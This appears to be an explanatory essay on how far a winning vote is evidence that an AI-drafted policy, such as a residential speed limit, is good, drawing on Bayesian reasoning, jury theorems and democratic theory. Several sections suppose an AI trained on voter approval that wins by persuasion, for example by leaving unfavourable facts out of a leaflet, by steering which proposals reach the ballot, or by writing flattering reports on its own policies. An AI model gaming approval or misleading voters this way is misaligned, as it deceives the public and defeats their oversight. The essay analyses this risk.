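# Is winning a vote evidence that an AI-proposed policy is good?

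## What a winning vote can and cannot tell an observer

Suppose a city asks an AI system to draft an ordinance, and the system proposes cutting the speed limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 miles an hour. The system also writes the leaflet supporting the change, answers residents' questions, and estimates that injuries will fall by a quarter while drivers lose about a minute per trip. The ordinance wins 58% of the vote. An observer then has to decide how much evidence this result gives that the ordinance is good, because voters may have recognised a good policy, been persuaded by a well-written leaflet, or both.

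Philosophers have argued since at least Rousseau about what a majority establishes when it wins, and probability theory has an exact rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. AI changes who or what proposes the policy. Developers train many AI systems to produce text that people approve of, and this training may make a system better at policy, at persuasion, or at some mixture of the two that nobody has measured.

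### Authority, preference and evidence

People easily confuse three conclusions they draw from a winning vote: that residents must obey the ordinance, that residents want it, and that it is good.

Whether residents must obey is a matter of authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes as a right to issue commands and possibly to enforce them. On most accounts, a law can have authority without being good. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, David Estlund finds the opposite view, that a law binds people only if it is right, implausible. He calls this a correctness theory. Many laws will be mistaken even under good conditions, and after a close vote nearly half the voters may think the new law is one of them. On a correctness theory, they would all deny any duty to comply. A driver who thinks the new speed limit is foolish still has to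 slow down. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* takes from Thomas Christiano, is that a person who ignores a law made by equal votes claims a larger say than everyone else.

A win is also some evidence of what people want, though scholars dispute this. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that vote results are too unstable and ambiguous to reveal any popular will. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, recounts Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn's reply that a vote can be evidence of the popular will without constituting it. In the speed-limit case, residents want safe streets and short journeys, and they voted on their beliefs about how the ordinance would affect both. Few care about the limit for its own sake. If the leaflet exaggerated the fall in injuries, some yes votes reflect both a real wish for safety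 and a mistake about how to get it.

An observer who asks whether a win is evidence that the ordinance is good needs a measure of goodness other than the vote itself. Philosophers call this an independent standard. Schwartzberg takes her definition from Joshua Cohen, who in 1986 described it as a standard of what is just, or good for the community, that does not depend on what people currently agree about or how they vote. The number of injuries two years later would qualify, and so would a theory of justice. Estlund widens the choice by requiring the standard to be logically independent only of the actual procedure that produced the decision. The standard may refer to an imaginary procedure, so the observer could judge the residents' choice by what the same residents would have chosen after a long debate with accurate figures. From here on, policy quality means how well a policy does by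 whatever independent standard the observer has stated.

Rousseau thought winning a vote was very closely linked to being right. He wrote that a citizen on the losing side learns from the result that he was wrong about the general will. The encyclopedia's article on democracy points out that this view seems to require people to obey in thought as well as in action. It adds that scientists in a minority do not conclude they are mistaken just because they are outnumbered, though it may make them doubt their view. How much doubt is reasonable depends on how often majorities approve bad policies.

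A public dispute in November 2026 showed how easily people confuse authority with evidence when an AI makes the proposal. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Proponents base this view on track records. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that autonomous cars are safer than human drivers, and that refusing to give an AI control becomes irrational once it prevents disasters better than any person can. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported keeping people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender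 human free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he said that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never trade legitimacy for efficiency. He also said the Axios report had blurred the difference between an AI governing society and an AI completing a task, but Axios stood by its reporting.

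The argument from safer cars is about evidence, while Amodei's answer is mostly about authority. He thinks a system that made better decisions than people would not gain a right to rule them by doing so. An AI-drafted ordinance that goes to the ballot seems to meet his condition, because residents still make the decision. But there is no equivalent of the crash statistics for the ordinance, and it is tempting to treat the 58% vote as a substitute.

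### If a fair procedure is all that matters

Some philosophers would reject the question of whether a winning vote is evidence that a policy is good. Pure proceduralism is the view that a democratic decision is legitimate if it came out of a fair process, whatever its content. According to the encyclopedia's article on legitimacy, the usual reason for this view is that people have deep and lasting disagreements about what makes a policy good. Without a shared standard, only a fair process can make a decision legitimate. Schwartzberg defends a related view called judgment democracy. She regards voters as judges and wants institutions that help them judge well, but she gives up the claim that there is a correct answer for them to find.

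Estlund objects that nothing could be fairer between two options than a coin toss, yet hardly anyone would set speed limits that way, so people who prefer a vote must care about something besides fairness. He thinks they care, in part, about the tendency of voting and debate to produce better decisions. In reply, Christiano holds that only democracy treats people publicly as equals, and other proceduralists argue that only equal votes keep some citizens from being subordinate to the rest. Schwartzberg says that a coin suits decisions we want to keep reasons out of, whereas political decisions should be sensitive to reasons.

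Her reply may face a difficulty that Estlund had already raised. Anyone who credits a procedure with recognising the better reasons is ranking reasons by a standard outside the procedure, and so still relies on an independent standard. It is not clear whether her hope for "careful, reflective judgments" avoids this difficulty. A developer who explains that the AI's ordinance won because its arguments were better certainly faces it, and has to defend that explanation as a claim about evidence.

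If the proceduralist is right about ends, though, there is no fact about how many minutes of drivers' time one broken leg is worth beyond what residents decide, so the vote cannot be evidence of such a fact. But whether the ordinance would reduce injuries on residential streets by a quarter still does not depend on how residents vote. Christiano leaves room for this. In a passage that the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2017) quotes to criticise him, citizens define the aims of the society and legislators devise the means, and whether some means will achieve an aim is a question of fact.

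For a proceduralist, then, the question of whether a winning vote is evidence of a good policy matters less, though how much less depends on the policy. Schwartzberg uses the example of welfare law. A voter might try to predict which bill would most reduce poverty, or which would most reduce fraud, and choosing between those questions already means choosing an end. If most of democratic politics is argument over ends, predictions matter less than theorists of wise crowds suppose. In the speed-limit case, the evidence question still matters a good deal, because the leaflet made two forecasts and the residents who believed them could not check either before voting.

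### How much a win should move an observer

Let "good" mean that the ordinance meets a stated standard, for instance that injuries fall by at least a fifth within two years and the average trip lengthens by less than two minutes. The observer then needs two numbers: how often policies that meet the standard win their votes, and how often policies that fail it win. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of a win, that is, how many times more probable a win is if the policy is good than if it is bad. The rule for using it is short:

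odds after the win = odds before the win × likelihood ratio

An observer who has no idea whether the ordinance is good puts the odds at one to one, a probability of 50%. If voters approve 90% of good policies and 30% of bad ones, a winning vote has a likelihood ratio of 3. It raises the odds to three to one, a probability of 75% that the ordinance is good. The 30% is called the false approval rate.

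Suppose a skilled persuader now argues for every proposal, good or bad, and this raises the false approval rate to 80%. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so a win raises the probability that the policy is good from 50% to only about 53%. Good policies win as often as before, but bad policies now win nearly as often, so the observer learns almost nothing from a win.

These and two further cases, all starting from 50%, look like this (the win rates are invented for illustration):

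| Good policies win | Bad policies win | Likelihood ratio of a win | Probability of a good policy after a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |

In the optimistic case, shown in the bottom row, an AI explains proposals candidly, including their faults. This might help voters reject bad ones, and a win would then be stronger evidence than it was before the AI arrived. A persuasive case for a policy weakens the vote as evidence only when it works about as well for bad policies as for good ones. As the column for losses shows, when a skilled persuader backs a proposal, a loss is still somewhat informative, and more so than a win, because a proposal that fails despite expert advocacy is probably a poor one.

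The starting odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. If only one in ten of a system's proposals is good, a win with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability that the ordinance is good from 10% to 25%, so it is still more likely bad than good. With the persuader, the same win raises the probability to only about 11%.

None of these figures is the 58% vote share, which is not the probability that the winning side is right. The calculation so far has used only the fact that the policy won. The margin could add evidence, but only for an observer who knew what margins good and bad policies usually get. A large electorate does not settle the matter either. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes jury theorems as theorems about the ability of groups to make correct decisions. Their most hopeful results apply when each vote is a separate piece of evidence, which may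 not be the case if residents all put their questions to the same chatbot.

To estimate the two win rates, an observer needs cases where the right answer is already known. *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (Estlund and Landemore 2018) describes an objection to testing a democratic procedure this way, which is that anyone with independent access to the right answers doesn't need the procedure. But the observer doesn't need to know the answer to the question on the ballot. They can estimate the rates from past ordinances whose effects are known, or from questions with settled answers, much as a doctor can learn how far to trust a cheap test by comparing it with an expensive one on a few hundred patients, then use the cheap test on everyone else. I think the harder problem is whether rates from past human campaigns still hold when an AI writes the leaflet.

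### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the outputs it produces. A scoring rule gives each output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The system can learn to score well without being shown how.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using scores based on people's opinions. In its common form, people compare two outputs and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model to predict people's preferences, and then train the first system to earn high scores from that predictor. Chatbot developers have relied heavily on this method because people can often recognise a helpful answer even when they could not write down a rule for one. Votes could replace these judgments under the same principle. For example,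 a developer might reward a system that drafts ordinances whenever a panel of residents backs one of its drafts.

The residents, however, respond to the ordinance and the argument for it together. If 50% of a panel supports a draft, the system could raise support to 60% in two ways. It could exempt the roads that ambulances use, which removes a real fault, or it could leave the ordinance alone and drop the paragraph about ambulances from the leaflet. The second gain is purely a persuasive effect, a change in support caused by the case made for a policy rather than by a change in the policy. Both revisions receive the same reward, so training reinforces them equally. Which habit the system learns will depend on which is easier to find and on what the panel can check. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people make it a target, gives some reason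 to fear that the system will learn to change the leaflet instead of fixing the ordinance.

Better drafting raises the share of good policies among the system's proposals, which improves the odds before the vote. Better persuasion raises the false approval rate, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose half of a system's proposals are good, and it has the original win rates of 90% for good proposals and 30% for bad ones. It wins 60% of its votes. If training improved its drafting until five in six of its proposals were good, it would win 80%. It would also win 80% if training left the proposals unchanged but raised the false approval rate to 70%. After a win, the probability that the ordinance is good is about 94% for the better drafter and about 56% for the better persuader. Because both systems have the same record of wins, an observer who wants to know which one wrote the speed limit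 needs evidence other than votes, such as what happened to injuries after the system's earlier ordinances took effect.

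## Theory: when many votes track the truth

The best-known argument that majorities tend to be right comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician who published it in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is better by an independent standard. In the speed-limit case, the options are a 20-mile limit and the present 30, and the ordinance is "good" if it does better than the present limit. The theorem doesn't cover whether 25 would have been better still, because that option wasn't on the ballot. It applies less obviously to policy than to guilt or innocence, but Hawthorne argues in *Voting in Search of the Public Good* that at least some ballots are meant to identify which proposal will best promote the public good.

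Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that every voter has the same competence, a probability p of picking the better option, and that p is above one half. It also assumes that votes are independent, meaning that once the facts are fixed, one person's vote gives no information about another's. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right increases as the electorate grows and approaches certainty.

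Three voters with a competence of 0.55 do slightly better than one. All three are right 16.6% of the time and exactly two are right 40.8% of the time, so the majority is right a little over 57% of the time. In larger groups, each vote is like the toss of a coin that lands on the right answer 55% of the time. In 101 tosses, the average number of right answers is about five more than half, and the number typically differs from that average by about five. The majority is wrong only when the number falls at least five below its average, so it is right about 84% of the time. In 1,001 tosses, the average lead over half is ten times as large, about 50, but the typical deviation is only about three times as large, about 16. The majority is then right more than 99.9% of the time. The lead grows in proportion to the number of voters and the deviation only in proportion to its square root, so with any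 competence above one half, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if each voter has a 0.51 probability of being right, the majority among 100,000 voters would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They treat this as a reason to doubt the premises, since it would make any modern democracy practically infallible on yes-or-no questions of fact.

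*Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) extends the result to voters of unequal competence. A very large electorate is still almost certain to choose correctly as long as average competence stays above one half, although adding weak voters to a small group of experts can make the group worse. The problem is instead the assumption of independence, and it shows most clearly in what the theorem's premises imply for an observer.

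### What a margin is worth

Condorcet's theorem gives the probability of a correct result when the facts are known. An observer who knows the result has to infer the facts from it. List (2004) derives the likelihood ratio for this inference in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*.

Suppose h residents vote yes and k vote no. If the ordinance is good, each yes is a correct vote, with probability p, and each no is an error, with probability 1 − p. The chance of that exact set of ballots is pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ. If the ordinance is bad, the yes votes are the errors, and the chance is (1 − p)ʰpᵏ. In the ratio of the two, every no vote cancels a yes vote:

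likelihood ratio = (p / (1 − p))^(h − k)

The strength of the evidence depends only on the voters' competence and the winning margin in votes, not on the size of the electorate or the percentage who voted for the winner. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The split verdict is stronger evidence because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12, though most people would trust the unanimous jury more. At a competence of 0.55, the split verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 17 and the unanimous one about 11.

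At a competence of 0.51, a margin of 100 votes has a likelihood ratio of about 55, enough to raise an observer's confidence from 50% to 98%. The result is the same whether 200 people voted and split 150 to 50 or two million voted and split 1,000,050 to 999,950. List concludes that, on these premises, a rule requiring a fixed proportion, such as two thirds, has no good basis as a test of truth. An observer who thinks competence is 0.6, gives a claim one chance in a thousand beforehand, and wants to be 99% sure needs a margin of at least 29 votes. A unanimous 29-member jury would meet that requirement, as would 315 votes out of 600.

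Condorcet's formula left out the probability, before the vote, that a proposal is good, and List added it. Suppose each voter has a 51% chance of judging a proposal correctly. An observer who initially thinks the proposal is 50% likely to be good needs to see it win by 115 votes to become 99% confident. If only one in a hundred of an AI system's proposals were good, the observer would need a margin of 230 votes. In a city where 20,000 people vote, a proposal can win by that margin with less than 51% of the vote.

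Hardly anyone would accept a lead of 100 votes among two million as near-proof that a policy is good. The algebra is sound, so the fault must be in the premises. Two million independent voters with a competence of 0.51 would produce a margin of about 40,000 votes in one direction or the other, so a margin of 100 would be very unlikely. A 150 to 50 split among 200 such voters has a probability below one in a hundred billion. Either result is a reason to reject independence, or the figure of 0.51, before concluding anything about the policy.

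The speed-limit vote has the same problem. If 20,000 residents voted and 58% said yes, the margin was 3,200 votes, and at a competence of 0.51 the formula gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 4 followed by 55 zeros. No city ballot is evidence that strong. The ratio is so large because the formula treats every ballot as independent evidence, when many residents had read the same leaflet.

### Causes that reach many voters at once

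Common causes can link people's votes even when the voters don't influence one another, so a secret ballot is not enough to make votes independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and forbids them to talk to each other. The economists still read the same balance sheets, which make banks look healthier than they are, and share assumptions about how to interpret them. If one of them is wrong, the others probably are too. Even weather that gives them all a headache would link their answers.

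Persuasion is also a common cause. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1989 that a voter who is convinced by someone's argument still decides independently, unlike one who copies another person's vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that Condorcet's premise requires a stronger kind of independence. Two residents may each weigh the leaflet's arguments carefully, but if the leaflet is misleading, both are likely to vote the wrong way.

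Krishna Ladha did much of the early work on this problem in the 1990s. As Dietrich and Spiekermann recount, he showed that shared information typically makes votes correlated even when voters never influence each other, and he proved jury theorems that assume less than full independence. One of these theorems covers voters whom an observer cannot tell apart. A majority of such voters is more likely to be right than a single voter, but outside extreme cases its chance of being right never approaches certainty.

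Even a small correlation between voters can greatly limit the benefit of adding more of them. Suppose the correlation between any two voters is 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always get the same questions right. The share of correct votes among a million such people then varies about as much as it would among 100 independent voters. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, using the bell curve as an approximation. Kaniovski (2008) proved that, in one model of correlated votes, enlarging a jury can make it less reliable until it passes a certain size.

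One way to preserve independence is to treat theCommon causes of votes as fixed. Given this leaflet, this chatbot and this week's news, the remaining differences between residents' votes have private causes, such as how well each resident slept. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, accepts this approach but shows that competence must then exceed one half on this particular ballot, with this particular leaflet. People may well be right on most ballots, but some ballots come with misleading evidence, and on those most voters will be wrong. Competence can be defended by averaging over many ballots, but then the circumstances are no longer fixed, and independence fails again.

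The observer also cannot check whether voters were competent on this ballot. With 20,000 votes that are independent in the repaired sense, a 58% result means that residents had, on average, about a 58% chance of voting yes. Their competence was therefore about 0.58 if the ordinance is good and 0.42 if it is bad. To tell which, the observer would have to know whether the leaflet misled people, which requires knowing whether the ordinance is good. Dietrich remarks that it may be harder to determine whether voters are competent on a given problem than to solve the problem.

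The 20,000 ballots therefore amount to roughly one piece of evidence, and we cannot learn the likelihood ratio of that evidence by counting more ballots from the same campaign.

### An electorate with one source of information

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) formalizes this difficulty in a theorem. It first describes jurors who each view the crime scene from a different angle and find a separate clue. Every new juror adds evidence, so Condorcet's conclusion could hold. But in a courtroom all the jurors hear the same witnesses, so a larger jury has no more evidence than a small one. For example, if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair could mislead a thousand jurors as easily as twelve.

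In this model, the facts influence the votes only through the evidence. Competence is the probability that a voter reads the evidence as an ideal reader would, meaning someone who draws the best possible conclusion from it without knowing the truth. Given the evidence, voters are independent of one another. As their number grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal reader approaches certainty. But the majority's chance of being right approaches only the chance that the evidence points the right way, because adding voters can't correct misleading evidence.

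This puts a ceiling on what an observer can learn. Suppose the evidence favours yes for a share a of good policies and a share b of bad ones, and let R be the likelihood ratio from List's margin formula. In the shared-evidence model the likelihood ratio is

(aR + 1 − a) / (bR + 1 − b)

which can never rise above a/b, however large the margin. With a competence of 0.55, and evidence that points the right way 80% of the time for good and bad policies alike, the two models compare as follows.

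| Winning margin in votes | Likelihood ratio, independent votes | Likelihood ratio, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 55 | 3.7 |
| 50 | about 23,000 | 4.0 |
| 100 | about 520 million | 4.0 |

An observer who starts at 50% confidence can reach at most 80%. Dietrich and List point out that if a court required 95% certainty, even a unanimous verdict from a ten-million-member jury would not be enough.

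In the speed-limit case, most of the electorate's information may come from the proposer. Suppose the AI system's material would lead a typical reader to vote yes on 95% of good ordinances and 75% of bad ones. The ceiling is then 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.27, so an observer who gave the ordinance a 50% chance of being good should raise that to at most about 56%, even after the largest possible landslide. If the system can write an equally convincing leaflet for any ordinance, good or bad, the ceiling is 1 and a win should not raise the observer's estimate at all.

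This calculation uses the model's arithmetic but replaces its ideal reader with a typical one. The ideal reader would presumably discount a leaflet whose author wanted a yes vote, but real residents may discount it too little.

Residents do know things they didn't learn from a leaflet. One has seen children nearly hit outside a school, and another drives the same streets for a living and knows where traffic already crawls. This knowledge differs from person to person, so it could make a large electorate more accurate than the leaflet. Talking to neighbours may spread it. Dietrich and Spiekermann think discussion before a vote can help, even though it gives voters more common causes, because a person who hears several sources is harder to mislead than someone who hears only one.

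A fairly small share of voters who copy a leader can outweigh all this private knowledge. In a 1989 model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, which Dietrich and Spiekermann summarise, each voter has some chance of copying an opinion leader and otherwise judges alone with competence p. The majority in a large electorate is still almost certain to be right only if the chance of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p). For a competence of 0.55, the limit is one in eleven. Above the limit, the majority in a large electorate is right exactly when the leader is, and everyone else's independent judgment affects only the margin.

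The city's chatbot could take the leader's role and always recommend its own ordinance. If 12% of residents follow it and the rest judge for themselves, each with a 0.55 chance of being right, a good ordinance gets about 60% of the vote and a bad one about 52%. Both win, so winning has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The vote share would still help an observer who knew how many people had followed the chatbot. If 12% had, a result of 58% would be closer to what a good ordinance gets than to what a bad one gets. If 20% had, a good ordinance would get 64% and a bad one 56%, so 58% would be evidence that the ordinance is bad. List found a related effect when he dropped the assumption that voters recognise good and bad options equally well. If they recognise a good option more easily than a bad one, a narrow win can be evidence that the option is bad. But ballots do not record who followed the chatbot,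 so the observer would have to measure its persuasive effect separately.

### Competence below one half and the case for large electorates

When competence is below one half, Condorcet's result reverses, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. At a competence of 0.45, a majority of 1,001 independent voters is wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The margin formula then gives a likelihood ratio below 1, so each additional vote in the winning margin makes it less likely that the policy is good.

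Dietrich doubts that people could stay wrong more often than right across a broad class of questions, because anyone who noticed could vote the other way. But voters can notice only if they find out when they were wrong, and residents who never see injury figures for earlier ordinances may not. Some critics of democracy also hold that voters share systematic errors about whole subjects. Dietrich's argument also doesn't cover a single ballot with misleading material, where competence can be low even if the same people usually judge well.

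A large electorate can get such ballots wrong even when its average competence across questions is good. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half of all questions are easy, and each voter has a 99% chance of getting them right, while the other half are hard, and the chance is 49%. A voter picked at random is right 74% of the time. A majority of 10,001 voters gets practically every easy question right but only about 2% of the hard ones, so it is right about 51% of the time, which makes holding a vote less reliable than asking one random person.

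In *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy*, Goodin and Spiekermann (2018) defend the Condorcet jury theorem against those who dismiss it as a mathematical curiosity. They reinterpret its premises so that they apply more widely, then ask which political practices, including discussion, following leaders and taking cues, make the most of a majority's tendency to find the truth. The chapter *Independence Revisited* explains that votes may need to be independent only given the evidence, the common causes or the whole situation in which people decide. It then derives the Best Responder Corollary, a jury theorem meant for electorates whose votes depend on one another through common causes. Goodin and Spiekermann also accept that campaigns can undermine a majority's judgment, and they end with the Trump campaign and the Brexit referendum as case studies.

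Dietrich and Spiekermann make the defence precise by replacing Condorcet's competence premise with a weaker one. Voters may be worse than chance on some ballots, provided that each level of competence above one half is at least as common as the level equally far below it, so 0.6 must occur at least as often as 0.4. The mixture of 0.99 and 0.49 breaks this rule, because 0.49 is common and 0.51 never occurs. If votes are also independent given all their common causes, larger electorates are at least as reliable as smaller ones. As the electorate grows, its reliability approaches the share of ballots on which competence exceeds one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half.

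One of their illustrations has the following mixture:

| Competence on the ballot | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ballots | 10% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

A single voter is right 57% of the time here. A majority vote among 101 people is right about 65% of the time, and larger electorates do not do noticeably better. If these figures hold for both good and bad policies, a win has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 and raises an observer's probability that the policy is good from 50% to 65%.

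This conclusion is much weaker than Condorcet's and much easier to believe. In a large electorate, the remaining errors come almost entirely from ballots held in misleading circumstances, so better education or public information can reduce errors that adding more voters would not. Critics object that nobody knows how competent voters actually are. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that their premise only requires certain probabilities to be larger than others. That is a fair reply when the choice is between a large electorate and a small one, but judging how much evidence a single win provides requires the probabilities themselves.

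The premise also depends on how questions reach the ballot. It is plausible for questions that arise in ordinary politics, most of which nobody has designed to be confusing. A proposer that drafts many ordinances and leaflets, and puts forward those most likely to pass, can change which questions residents vote on. Bad ordinances that residents would recognize as bad drop out before the vote, and those with convincing leaflets stay in. Competence is then below one half on most of the bad ordinances that reach the ballot, even though residents are no worse at judging than before.

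## Theory: other arguments that democracies choose well, and their critics

Jury theorems address whether voters will pick the better of two options already on the ballot. Other defences of democracy focus on how a group finds good options before a vote or corrects bad ones afterwards.

### Diverse groups as problem solvers

The best-known argument about finding options comes from a computer simulation that Hong and Page (2004) describe in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Problem solvers search a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. In the city's case, each point could be a different draft of the speed ordinance, and its value could be how good that draft is. Each solver follows a list of three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points that many steps ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher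 value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a team, each solver starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends at a point that none of them can improve on.

With steps of up to 12, there are 1,320 possible solvers. Hong and Page scored each one alone, then compared the ten best with ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the best ten averaged 92.56 and the random ten 94.53. With steps of up to 20, the gap was wider, with the best ten averaging 93.52 and the random ten 96.08. The best solvers used many of the same steps, so they stopped at many of the same places, while the random ten had more different steps to try.

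Hong and Page also proved a theorem meant to explain this result. Under its conditions, a large enough random group outperforms an equally large group of the best performers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), which imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by 50 throws almost certainly includes all six. The best 50 from 10,000 throws are almost certainly 50 copies of the single best solver. The theorem's premises imply that no solver always finds the best answer alone, that all six together always do, and that 50 copies of a solver do no better than one. The random group therefore wins, but only because it contains every solver, including the best. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs an added condition that no two answers have the same value.

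Hong and Page had acknowledged that the copies are identical only because the version they published is simple, and wrote that in a more general version the best solvers are merely similar. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but values what she says about randomness. When Thompson reran the simulation, teams built to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median random team, so she credited Hong and Page's result to randomness. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, replies that the lesson is to be clearer about how to measure diversity. Hong and Page's measure compares two lists position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different although they contain the same three steps. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in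 *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, built teams that repeated as few steps as possible, and these teams beat random ones.

Grim and colleagues also found that the original result depends on the kind of problem. When the values around the circle are random, a solver's score on one circle is only weakly correlated with its score on the next (0.16), so the "best" solvers are mostly lucky. Neighbouring drafts of an ordinance are probably about equally good, since a limit of 21 miles an hour would do much the same as a limit of 20. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar values, the correlation rose above 0.95 and teams of the best solvers did slightly better than diverse teams. Diverse teams did better again when solvers had a wider range of steps to draw on. When all the members searched at once from the best point found so far, teams that mixed top performers with random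 members beat teams made up of only one or the other.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, conclude from their replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models are not reliable evidence of when it does. The modest lesson Mayo-Wilson draws from the result seems about right: it is not a conceptual truth that the best team consists of the best individuals.

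### From problem solving to ballots

The political theorist Hélène Landemore applied the result to democracy in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2012). She argues that, other things being equal, a more inclusive group deliberates better, and that the members of a legislature too small to include everyone should be chosen by lot. In one of her examples, three French deputies are looking for a city to host a pilot programme. The first suggests Marseille, which is worth 7 out of 10, and the second says Paris (8) would be better. The third objects that Paris is expensive and proposes Grenoble (9), which prompts the first to think of Caen (10), which he already knew about. Each deputy accepts a better suggestion as soon as he hears it.

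Much of the argument depends on that last step. Landemore says the model assumes an "oracle", a person, machine or intuition that can tell the group accurately and with little effort what any proposal is worth. She also describes her argument as purely a priori. But an observer of the speed-limit vote wants to find out whether residents can recognise a good ordinance, which the model assumes. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that under the theorem's conditions the group always ends in unanimity, while Landemore accepts that real deliberation rarely does. If residents agree about what would make an ordinance good, a 58% vote is a sign that they had no oracle.

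Diversity in finding options therefore mainly affects how likely an ordinance is to be good before the vote. It is more likely to be good if many different people have worked on it. When one AI system writes every draft, the observer loses that reason for confidence, and asking the system for a hundred drafts may not restore it. Thompson complained that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, which ten people would be unlikely to do. Copies of an AI model vary more than that, but they probably miss most of the same things. A very capable system might still write better drafts than a crowd, but the success of mixed teams in the simulation gives the city some reason to invite drafts from traffic engineers, residents' groups and rival systems as well.

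Residents can still screen the AI's draft in diverse ways. A paramedic might notice that the ordinance slows ambulances, and a bus driver might notice that it disrupts the timetable. In the simulation, the whole team adopts an improvement that one member finds, but in a referendum that person has only one vote. Suppose 3% of residents spot a serious fault, tell nobody and vote no, while 58% of the others vote yes. The ordinance still passes with 56%. Diverse screening works only if the people who see a fault can tell the rest before the vote and someone can amend the draft. An observer may learn more from the objections residents raised, and from what the city did about them, than from the final count.

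### Trying policies and correcting them

The American philosopher John Dewey thought of democracy as a kind of public inquiry, in which people try a policy, see what happens and revise it. In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), Elizabeth Anderson compares this account with Condorcet's theorem and with Hong and Page's. She prefers Dewey's because it explains why democracies include people who know different things, hold discussions as well as votes, and get feedback through regular elections and protests. People who live with a policy know what harm it does, and democracy gives them ways to report it.

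On this view, the speed-limit vote starts the experiment. The skilled persuader's first win, discussed earlier, raised the probability that the ordinance is good only from 50% to 53%. After two years the city votes again on whether to keep the limit. If residents who have lived with such limits keep 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, a vote to keep it raises the probability from 53% to about 72%. The second vote is this informative only if residents judge the limit by their experience of it rather than by what they remember from the leaflet.

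Feedback also needs effects large enough to see. In a city with 100 injuries a year on these streets, a fall of a quarter means about 150 over two years instead of 200, a drop that would rarely happen by chance. In a town with 12 a year, it means 18 instead of 24, which could easily be luck, so residents could keep a useless limit or repeal a good one. Some policies, such as selling a public water company on a 99-year contract, cannot be tried and then reversed. And if the AI system that proposed the limit also writes the report on how it went, voters could be relying on the same source in the second vote as in the first.

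Some readers of Dewey go further and say that a policy succeeds when the public, on reflection, is satisfied with its results, and that there is no fixed, independent standard behind that judgment. On this view, a later vote to keep the limit would come close to showing directly that the limit is good. It would then matter even more that residents hear about the results from someone other than the proposer, because a flattering report could be enough to satisfy them.

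Dewey's account also gives an observer reason to examine why 42% voted no. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Fabienne Peter objects that theories built around correct answers tend to treat lasting dissent as error, even though critical engagement between opposing views may bring out things that nobody yet understands well. If most of the no votes came from one district, a Deweyan would look there for side effects of the policy.

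### Better than chance

David Estlund, whose objection to coin tosses came up earlier, asks less of democracy than Condorcet or Landemore does. In his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*, he argues that a democratic law has authority if the process behind it tends to do better than chance and this claim is acceptable to all qualified points of view. A qualified point of view is, roughly, one reasonable enough that its objections count. His model is the jury trial, whose verdicts have force because trials are fairly reliable, although some are wrong. He is especially concerned with how well governments avoid great evils such as war, famine and economic collapse.

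A process can meet this standard even if its approval of a single law is very weak evidence that the law is good. If good proposals win 55% of their votes and bad ones 45%, voters are doing better than chance, but a win raises the probability that a proposal is good only from 50% to 55%. Estlund can accept this because his theory is about authority rather than evidence.
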